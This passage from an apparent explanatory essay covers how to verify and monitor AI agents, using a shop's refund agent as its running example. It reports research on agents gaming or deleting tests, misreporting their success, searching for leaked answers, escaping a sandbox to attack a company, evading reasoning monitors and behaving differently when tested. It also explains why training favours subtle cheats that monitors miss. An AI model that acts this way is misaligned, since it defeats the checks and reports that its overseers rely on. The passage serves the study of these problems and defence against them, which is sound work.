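| Look up the order | Allows it, and records that the order exists but the customer has not shipped the return |
| Check the return policy | Allows it, and records that the agent must verify receipt before any refund |
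| Refund 127 | Blocks it, because the return has not arrived |
| Ask for confirmation of the return | The agent has changed its plan |

A schema would have accepted the blocked call, since the order number and the amount were valid. The monitor could block it only because it had stored the results of the earlier calls. Those results go out of date. If the agent looks up an order on Monday and pays on Friday, a colleague may have refunded the customer in between, so the monitor should require a fresh lookup before the payment.

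Barke and Murali separate mistakes that an agent can still correct from those it can't. An agent that skips a confirmation can go back and get it, but it can't unsend an email. After a mistake the agent can't correct, the monitor can only stop it, restart the task or call in a person.

### Where agents differ from programs

Most of these techniques come from ordinary software. Barke and Murali identify three assumptions behind them that do not carry over cleanly.

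Contracts and tests assume a fixed artefact, but an agent can rewrite its own instructions. ETAS partially remedies this by letting an agent rewrite its prompts and workflows but not the contracts they must satisfy, and each new version has to pass the compiler before it runs. The remedy doesn't cover the agent's memory, because the compiler treats a saved note such as "the manager approves everything" as ordinary data.

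Rules for programs also use terms with definite meanings. Code can decide whether a refund exceeds 50 dollars, but it may take a model to decide whether food is rotten (Barke and Murali's example) or whether a photograph shows a damaged coat. If the shop's rule is to pay in full for damaged goods, a monitor can apply the rule correctly and still pay the wrong amount because the model misjudged the photograph. ContrAgent avoids this problem by using only terms that code can test, such as which tool the agent called, so it can't enforce a rule about damage unless somebody else has already decided whether the coat is damaged.

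Finally, a run can have more than one correct log, though engineers tend to assume it has only one. Suppose only one agent at a time may hold an order open for editing. The refund agent opens an order and hands the job to a helper, which also opens it. One logging program might record that the refund agent closed the order at the handover, so the log reads open, close, open, close, and the run follows the rule. Another might record that it closed the order after the helper finished, so the log reads open, open, close, close, and the same run breaks the rule. Barke and Murali conclude that engineers must define how a run becomes a log as carefully as they define the rules.

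A monitor can also miss a violation because its log has no term for it. Barke and Murali imagine an agent that has to answer all emails except those from no-reply addresses. Its log records only which emails it reads and sends. The agent reads an email, leaks a password and then sends a proper answer. The log contains one email read and one sent, which satisfies the rule, so no monitor that relies on this log can detect the leak.

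One solution is to forbid every action that the rules don't allow. If the agent may only read and answer emails, leaking a password by some other route is a violation, even if nobody anticipated it. But the agent could still leak the password in an answer, since answering is allowed. Preventing that requires a rule about content, for example that outgoing emails may not contain anything from a confidential source.

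Tests of ContrAgent suggest that such cases are common. In one test, attackers hid instructions in material that agents read, such as emails and search results. Of the attacks that ContrAgent failed to stop, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its task, and others did harm through the text of its reply.

### What existing agents check

In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) assessed the safeguards in 40 popular open-source agent systems, including the coding agents Codex and Gemini CLI. They found 496 call sites, places where the program calls a model and acts on the reply, and split the replies into 917 outputs with different uses. Of these, 48% reached control flow or execution, so they could determine what the program did next or run as code. Nearly three quarters of that 48% never reached a person.

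Weng and colleagues rank constraints by how hard they are to break. Suppose the shop's agent must not change customers' bank details. The shop can say so in the prompt, which works as long as the model complies. It can have code reject such changes, which works unless the code has a bug. Or it can leave out the tool that changes bank details, so the agent cannot change them. Of the 5,017 constraints in the 40 systems, about 22% existed only in the prompt, 70% had a check in code, and 8% relied on the agent lacking the capability. The prompt-only constraints included 268 about form, such as the maximum length of a list, which code could have checked.

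To find missing checks, the researchers needed a standard that did not come from the code. They had one AI agent describe what each model call was meant to do, without mentioning how the program did it. Another agent saw only this description and wrote the contract the call should satisfy. A third extracted the actual constraints from the code without seeing that contract, and a fourth compared the two. Three of the researchers reviewed the results, checking every item in most steps and a sample in the two largest.

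Only 26 of the 492 call sites with a usable comparison (5.3%) met their whole expected contract, even though 82% of call sites had code checks both before and after the call. Among call sites whose output could steer the program, the rate was only slightly higher, at 5.8%.

A check that relies on a model's judgment is inadequate if it passes without a valid answer. The research assistant STORM asks a model to answer "Yes." or "No." to whether a topic is appropriate. Its code rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so it would approve a topic after a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer. Gemini CLI has an optional safety check in which a model judges whether an action complies with a policy. The program allows the action if the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails.

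The 5.3% figure is so low partly because a single unmet condition fails the whole call site. A fairer measure is the share of individual conditions the systems failed to meet, which was still 63%. For most of these unmet conditions, the program checked the right thing, but only for some values or on some paths.

Most of the 1,697 gaps posed no security threat either. Weng and colleagues judged 290 of them exploitable, and in 114 of these the missing condition would have stopped or limited the attack. They traced these 114 gaps to 60 underlying faults and managed to trigger 38 of the faults. Some occurred without an attacker. In all five test runs, for example, the assistant JARVIS chose a tool outside the list of candidates it was given. Small changes to the code stopped the original attack in all 38 cases, but some risk remained in 15.

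Other analysts might have written different contracts, and commercial systems with private code might do better or worse. The attacks also ran on one substitute model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so they show that these faults can occur, but not how often they would occur with each system's usual model.

### Safe parts, unsafe whole

Checking each call against a contract is not enough, because actions that are each allowed can together break a rule. Suppose the shop gives a purchasing agent a budget of 1,000 dollars and forbids single orders above 400 dollars. The agent buys hangers for 350 dollars, boxes for 380 and labels for 390. Each order is within the limit, but together they cost 1,120 dollars. Barke and Murali use a similar case to argue that a monitor must keep a running total and reject the purchase that would exceed the budget.

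A rule about the order of operations, like `ApprovedPayment`, can't express a spending limit because it contains no amounts. ContrAgent keeps counters for such limits. The total must also include spending by everyone who can use the money. If two agents each have their own monitor and running total, both can stay under 1,000 dollars while the shop spends almost 2,000.

Rules can also fail to carry over when one agent delegates work to another. Tan and colleagues cite a bug report about Goose, an open-source agent. The main session required a person's approval for sensitive tools, but a helper it started ran in automatic mode and used those tools without approval. Song tries to prevent such failures by writing a contract for the whole system first, then separate contracts for each agent and each handover.

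An agent's configuration can have the same problem before the agent runs. Suppose the shop's prompt tells the agent to pay eligible refunds promptly. The policy makes a refund eligible once the warehouse has received the item, and the agent's tools let it look up orders and send payments. A reviewer could reasonably approve each of these on its own. But the agent has no tool for checking what the warehouse has received, so it must either refuse every refund or guess. If it guesses, it will pay for coats that customers haven't returned. Barke and Murali recommend checking prompts, tools and policies against one another before launch, which would reveal that the policy depends on a fact the agent can't look up.

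Types avoid much of this trouble because they guarantee less. Milner could prove that well-typed parts make a well-typed whole, and ETAS can calculate the effects of a workflow from those of its parts. Neither method can show that the whole stays within a budget that none of the parts specifies. Xiao and colleagues can test whether a set of contracts contradicts itself, as when one allows at most five calls to a tool and another requires more than seven. They leave combining the contracts of several agents to future work.

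### Testing the whole agent

Contracts catch only the failures that somebody described, so the shop also needs integration tests that run the agent with its tools, its database and a test version of the payment service. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) explains why end-to-end tests are difficult for agents, and most of its reasons apply to smaller integration tests too.

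Integration tests for agents need realistic requests and an environment close to the real one. They must check changes to files, databases and outside services as well as the agent's reply. The agent may take a different route each time, and several routes may be acceptable. The cause of a failed test can be hard to find, because a wrong decision at step 7 may have no visible effect until step 50.

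Fakes are also harder to build for agents. An ordinary program's calls to the payment service are fixed in its code, so a fake only has to return realistic responses. An agent reads a description of each tool before deciding whether to use it. If the fake's description differs from the real one, the agent may pass the test and still misbehave in the shop.

A test can allow for agents taking different routes by checking only the final state of the database, as the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench does. But this ignores how the agent got there. Xiao and colleagues checked recorded runs from the benchmark against its written policies. They found that in 46% of the telecom runs the benchmark counted as successes, OpenAI's o4-mini had taken an action before looking up the customer's data usage.

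The same study shows how much such results depend on the choice of rules. Depending on the field, Claude 3.7 completed 25% to 60% of tasks in all four attempts, but it never did so without breaking at least one rule. The main reason was a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, it completed 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks in the three fields in all four attempts with no violations. A team should therefore decide which rules matter before it counts violations.

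Huo and colleagues want developers to write automated tests for traces. Many teams already record traces and read them when something goes wrong, but they seldom turn what they find into tests that run on every change. The shop could require evidence of a return before every refund, but not one exact sequence of calls, because an agent that reads the policy before looking up the order has done nothing wrong.

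The shop also has to decide when it has tested enough. Code coverage is little help, because the program around the refund agent may be a short loop that sends the conversation to the model, runs the tool the model chooses and repeats. A test of one easy refund could run nearly every line of it. But with five tools there are 625 possible sequences of four calls, and that test covers only one. Counting sequences isn't a good measure either, because many of them make no sense and the same sequence can turn out well or badly depending on what the tools return.

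Huo and colleagues suggest measuring how many patterns of tool use, kinds of delegation, memory states and external effects the tests have covered, much as engineers count the situations tested in coverage-driven verification of computer chips. The measure would also have to allow for repeated runs. No such measure has become standard, and teams mostly rely on their own judgement.

Song suggests, as a practical minimum, that every rule in a contract should have at least one test scenario and one automatic check. The shop would then test how the agent handles a customer who wants her money before she has sent back the coat, a warehouse database that times out, and a second partial refund that would take the total above the price. These tests wouldn't reveal a leaked password if the contract doesn't mention passwords. To find such faults, somebody has to read a sample of the traces and write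 a new rule for each fault they find.

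## Models that adapt to the checks

Writing a new rule for each fault works well if the agent keeps making the same kinds of mistakes whether or not a check would catch them. Fowler's imp is like this, but a language model may not be, because training on automatic checks strengthens whatever passes. The result may be a model that does the task well, or one that is good at test gaming, which means making a check pass without doing the task the check was meant to measure. (Researchers usually call this reward hacking.)

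### How training selects for passing

In each round of this kind of training, the model attempts a task many times, the tests score each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the ones that passed more likely. An attempt that games the tests gets the same score as one that solves the problem, so the algorithm makes both kinds of attempt more likely.

Suppose that on some hard tasks a model works honestly 99% of the time and games the tests 1% of the time. Honest attempts pass in 10% of cases and gaming passes in 90%. A simplified version of training multiplies the share of each approach by its pass rate, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. If *g* is the share of gaming, *a* its pass rate and *b* the pass rate of honest work, the share in the next round is

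*g*′ = *ga* / (*ga* + (1 − *g*)*b*)

Gaming rises from 1% to 8% after one round, 45% after two and 88% after three. Real training takes much smaller steps, but in the same direction. This can happen without anyone wanting it and without the model planning to deceive anyone.

The formula also shows when training does no harm. On easy tasks, where honest attempts might pass 99% of the time, gaming gets slightly rarer with each round. If the model never games the tests, *g* stays at zero.

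The obvious remedy is to add a monitor that looks for gaming and lowers the score when it finds some. Suppose a pass earns 1 point and a detected cheat costs 2. If the monitor catches gaming with probability *d*, gaming still pays better than honest work whenever

*a* − 2*d* > *b*

With the numbers above, that means whenever *d* is below 0.4. Suppose the monitor catches an obvious way of gaming the tests 80% of the time and a subtle way 10% of the time. On average, the obvious way earns −0.7 points, honest work earns 0.1 and the subtle way earns 0.7. Training will suppress the obvious way and strengthen the subtle one, so the monitor may raise fewer alarms while gaming becomes more common.

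*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) makes this argument in general terms and concludes that more training can make a model less safe. Separate training in good behaviour may not fix this, because a model that can tell the two kinds of training apart can learn to follow the rules in only one. A better monitor helps, but in Baum's view it leads to a cycle in which the model adapts and the monitor has to be improved again.

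Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) propose an alternative to penalizing a model for the cheats a monitor detects. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, they confine whatever the model learns from those cheats to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. This can also remove cheats that the monitor missed. So far they have tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

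### Tests that honest code cannot pass

Test gaming is hard to measure because a pass doesn't show how the code passed. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) addresses this by taking programming tasks from two existing benchmarks, SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench (a set of short puzzles), and changing the tests to contradict the written description. For the refund function, the description might still promise 5,000 cents back on day 10 while a test expects 4,000. Code that follows the description has to fail, so any pass is test gaming.

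In the "one-off" version of a task, a single expected value was wrong. In the "conflicting" version, the tests required two different answers to the same question. The instructions told the agent to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if it found a faulty test. A model wrote the altered tests, and for SWE-bench the researchers discarded any that the original human fix or the unchanged code passed. They could not do this for LiveCodeBench because it lacks standard solutions.

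GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, passed 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles from LiveCodeBench. The 54% is the strongest evidence of gaming, because an agent can't honestly write a function that passes two contradictory tests. In a one-off task, an agent might honestly suppose, as a human colleague might, that the test reflects a more recent decision than the description, although the instructions ruled this out.

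How often agents gamed the tests depended heavily on the setup. On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5's gaming rate fell from 92% with loose instructions to 1% with strict ones. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, strict instructions lowered it only from 66% to 54%, but it fell to 9% when the agent could also hand a faulty task to a person. The same option lowered the rate of another OpenAI model, o3, from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced gaming to almost nothing, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them without this drop in performance, but agents could still tailor their code to the tests.

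Zhong and colleagues also used models as monitors, which caught 86% to 89% of the gaming on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the multi-file SWE-bench tasks.

### Current rates

Newer models have improved, but unevenly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. It covers 20 models. This table combines some of its figures with others that Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, took from the same tests:

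| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These rates aren't comparable with those from ImpossibleBench, because Gray Swan uses ordinary tasks and defines cheating more broadly, to include crossing a boundary or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it. The error bars are also wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of the best models could easily change in another round of tests. Gray Swan says it pays for its public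 evaluations itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the choice of model matters at least as much as the choice of developer. Capability doesn't seem to explain the differences. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 report from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that every model tested for cheating attempted it in some cybersecurity evaluations, but more capable models did not attempt it consistently more or less often. The institute infers that the details of training matter a great deal.

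Cheating distorts a score more when no one looks for it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, had 22 models attempt 23 cybersecurity tasks and checked every trace. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest instructions reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when given those instructions.

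Task difficulty also matters, as the selection argument predicts. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave nine models 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, three times each, in an isolated environment that did not contain the solutions. Nearly every model still searched for the answer in the project's history or elsewhere on the machine, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Only two tasks prompted no such searches, and both were among the easier ones. Claude Opus 4.8 was essentially clean, since the one search that Gui's criteria flagged for it was a reasonable step in repairing a faulty build.

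Gui interprets the searching as a habit models learn from training in environments where the answer has leaked. That fits the evidence, but Gui did not observe the models' training and could not rule out other causes. Gui also gives no percentages and tested no GPT models, so the study can't show whether OpenAI's low score in Gray Swan's tests extends to tasks like these.

The best estimate for ordinary use is much lower. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that the agent severely misrepresented its success in about 2% of them. In one session, the agent removed a failing test that it could not convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests.

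The shop may not learn about such cases by asking the agent. When AISI asked models about their attempted cheating, they did not reliably admit to it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either.

Agents that work together can also pick up cheating from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. When agents were told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Rejecting the cheat offered little protection, because 34% of agents still cheated after seeing one that an AI reviewer had turned down. Keeping a shared record of failed attempts for agents to learn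 from may teach them to cheat.

Cheating can also do harm outside the test. According to Faisal, in July 2026 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

### Misalignment as a kind of bug

Developers have reduced test gaming in some models, which somewhat supports treating it as an ordinary defect. A few engineers who verify computer chips and self-driving cars go further and argue that many cases of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what the people it works for intend, are bugs that testing can find and developers can fix.

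Bugs and misalignment overlap, but neither category contains the other. A medical AI that misses a rare disease because its training included no examples has a bug but the right goal. A system that behaves well only while someone is testing it is misaligned, but it doesn't act like a bug, because the fault disappears when someone looks for it. The argument is about the many cases that are both, such as an agent that pursues the score it was given because nobody described the real goal well enough.

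The engineers' main tool is coverage-driven verification, the standard method for testing chips. A chip has too many possible inputs to test them all, as Dijkstra calculated for his multiplier. Engineers list the features of a situation that might matter and the values each can take. A program generates random situations from the list, automatic checkers check how the system behaves in each, and a record shows which combinations have come up. The engineers then adjust the program to generate more of the combinations that haven't come up.

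For the refund agent, the list might contain five ranges of days, three reasons for the return, three price bands and four customer moods, which makes 180 combinations. If all were equally likely, it would take about 1,040 random emails on average to cover every combination. With steering, 180 could be enough. Covering every combination doesn't prove that the agent is right, since each one includes countless possible emails, but the record does show which kinds of customer the shop has never tested.

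The list can also leave something out. A delivery robot once stopped at a street crossing and kept a wheelchair user from getting off the road. Nobody had written in its specification that a robot could be dangerous while doing nothing. The missing rule is obvious in hindsight, like the shop's missing rule about advertising party clothes to the bereaved. Random testing might have found the problem first by putting a stationary robot and a wheelchair at the same kerb, but only if somebody had put wheelchairs on the list and a checker had treated the blocked ramp as a failure.

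Suppose the shop's testers find 40 faults in January, 15 in February and 2 in March, although they keep trying new ideas. The agent may now be good enough that the remaining risk is acceptable. The testing may be missing the remaining faults, for example because the new emails resemble the old ones more than the testers realise. Or the agent may be adapting to the tests, by recognising them or by interfering with how they work. More than one of these can be true, and the falling count doesn't distinguish between them.

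Other evidence might show whether a model has learned to behave differently under test. Engineers can review the faults they have already fixed to see whether the last few follow the same pattern. They can also run new tests on older versions of the model. A model probably learns this behaviour gradually, so an early, clumsy version should be easier to catch. A gap between behaviour in obvious tests and behaviour in realistic ones would be a warning sign if it grew from version to version. To measure that gap, engineers need some tests that the model can't recognise, and those may be hardest to make for the most capable models.

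### Faults that testing hides

A 2022 objection to the whole approach is that repeated testing and fixing fails when people can't see a problem or don't recognise it as one, and these are the dangerous cases. People already solve most technical problems by testing and fixing, so if that works for AI, developers will probably manage without much special effort.

Training can make problems harder to see. Suppose the shop trains its model on ratings from employees, who always check the amount of a refund but never the card it goes to. Training will correct errors in the amount, but the model will still send refunds to the wrong card. If employees check confident-sounding replies less closely, training will also favour confidence. This can happen even with a simple model, because the ratings select for whatever the employees overlook.

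In other cases people see what a system does but don't know which question to ask about it. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and no short laboratory test would have revealed the effects of decades of exhaust fumes on public health. The example is imperfect, since some doctors warned about the lead in the 1920s. An AI adviser could help people spot such a danger, but only if they can check its advice. If two models give conflicting assessments of a design's safety, a person who can't follow either explanation still has to guess.

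The best reply is that testing doesn't simply work or fail. Training on human ratings fixes some faults and hides others, so what matters is how many of each. Suppose a share *h* of the faults is hidden and each round of testing removes half of the visible ones. After *n* rounds, the share that remains is

*h* + (1 − *h*) / 2<sup>*n*</sup>

With *h* at 0.1, about 13% of the faults remain after five rounds and 10% after ten. Further rounds remove almost no more, but the system is still much better than it was. The pessimist can answer that the last 10% may include the most important faults, and that *h* may grow if the fixes hide problems. The formula can't show who is right, because nobody knows *h* for a real system.

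People also disagreed about whether extra research on such methods does any good. Pessimists argued that companies already fix faults their customers notice, so the research helps only if the problem is slightly too hard for ordinary product development, and that such cases are rare. Critics answered that the problem could have many levels of difficulty, and that finding failures early can lead to better methods. The critics have the stronger case, because the claim that few cases fall in the middle of the range needs evidence, and the pessimists offered mostly analogies.

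Another objection is that large organisations have always rewarded people for hiding problems, and society has survived. The pessimists reply that no organisation has yet had the power to do irreparable damage to a whole society. The disagreement seems to depend mainly on whether failures can be repaired. Testing and fixing works when they can, as when a shop pays a wrong refund, apologises and corrects it. If the first serious failure can't be undone, the developers' ability to fix its cause quickly afterwards matters little.

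Part of this disagreement is about future systems more than present ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a forum post adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about later ones.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes the third explanation for the shop's falling fault count more than theoretical. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

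This model had the lowest rate of cheating in Gray Swan's tests. It may cheat less than the others, or it may behave better when it recognises a test, and the 0.8% figure is compatible with both. A model can notice a test and act exactly as it would have anyway, so recognition alone is not evidence of bad behaviour. Recognising a test does not always lead to good behaviour either. Some models in Gui's study wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a benchmark and kept looking for the answer.

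Still, awareness weakens what the shop can conclude from a good score. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 10% of all other cases. Its failure rate in testing is

0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

Suppose an agent fails 1% of the time in tests but 10% of the time with real customers, because it can tell that they aren't a test. Running more tests of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the 1%. The error bars on a release gate account for chance, but not for an agent that behaves differently once it is released.

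The shop can make its tests harder to recognise by building them from real emails and using the same tools and databases as the live system. It can also sample real work, as Zhang did, and compare the rate of misbehaviour there with the rate in tests. If the two rates are similar, the model's awareness of being tested probably has little effect on the test results. The comparison is less useful for rare disasters, because the shop would have to wait for one to happen.

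### Proof as a way out

Necula's proof-carrying code doesn't have this weakness, because a proof holds whether or not anyone is observing the program. This raises the question of whether developers could prove an AI system safe instead of testing it.

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed this in 2024, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their approach has a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. If *A*(*s*) is the action that the system takes in situation *s*, *W* gives the outcome of that action, and *S* is the set of acceptable outcomes, the proof has to establish that

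for every situation *s*, *W*(*s*, *A*(*s*)) is in *S*

When the outcome is uncertain, the guarantee can take the form of an upper limit on the probability of harm.

A common objection appeals to Rice's theorem. Take any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. The theorem says that no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property. The refund function shows why:

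```
def refund_after(paid: int, days: int) -> int:
    run(other_program)
    return refund(paid, days)
```

This function returns the right refund if `other_program` eventually stops, and runs forever if it doesn't. A procedure that could determine whether any given program pays correct refunds could therefore also determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. "Never causes harm" is also a property of what a program does, so according to the objection, nobody can verify that an AI is safe.

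The argument proves too much. It applies equally well to "adds two numbers", yet engineers verify adders all the time. They don't need a verdict on every program anyone could write, only one program that does the job and a proof that it does. Their checker can be incomplete, as long as it is sound. In practice they write the program and the proof together, and avoid constructions like `refund_after` that would make the proof difficult. The verified version of zlib exists despite Rice's theorem. (Strictly speaking, the theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has, but examining every state of a real computer would take far longer than Dijkstra's 10,000 years.)

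This reply is weaker for a language model, because nobody designed it with a proof in mind. Training produces billions of numbers that work well together for reasons nobody fully understands, and engineers try to avoid having to prove things about such a system afterwards. They may still be able to prove limited facts, for example that a network's output stays within certain bounds for a certain range of inputs. Or they can leave the network unproved and have it produce a plan together with a proof that the plan is safe. A small verifier then checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the network, and Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this.

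It is still difficult to state what harm is. In the Lean examples, people could read a theorem and check whether it matched what they meant, and even that was hard for `shop_never_loses`. A theorem about harm also depends on the world model, which leaves out parts of the world. Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws disclosed in 2018, let attackers obtain secrets by measuring small differences in timing. Even if someone had correctly proved that a program never outputs a password, the password could have leaked, because the usual mathematical description of a program doesn't include how long each step takes.

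The delivery robot example shows how quickly a specification grows. A robot can follow the rule "Never move towards a person who is less than a metre away" and still block a ramp. "Never stand in anyone's way" would prevent that, but it would also stop the robot from waiting on a busy pavement. "Never block someone who has no other safe route" is closer to what people want, but to prove that the robot follows it, the world model would have to represent who can step off a kerb and where the cars will be in the next ten seconds.

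A system that searches for plans with valid proofs also adapts to its check. It will find the plans that meet the formal statement most easily, and some of these will be easy because the statement or the world model has a gap.

A small, closed system has fewer gaps. The shop could prove that the total refunds on an order never exceed its price, as long as every payment goes through a single program that keeps the total. It couldn't prove that the agent never harms a customer, because that depends on people and events outside the shop's records. A refund within the limit might still go to a former husband who shares the account, and the records wouldn't show that this was dangerous.
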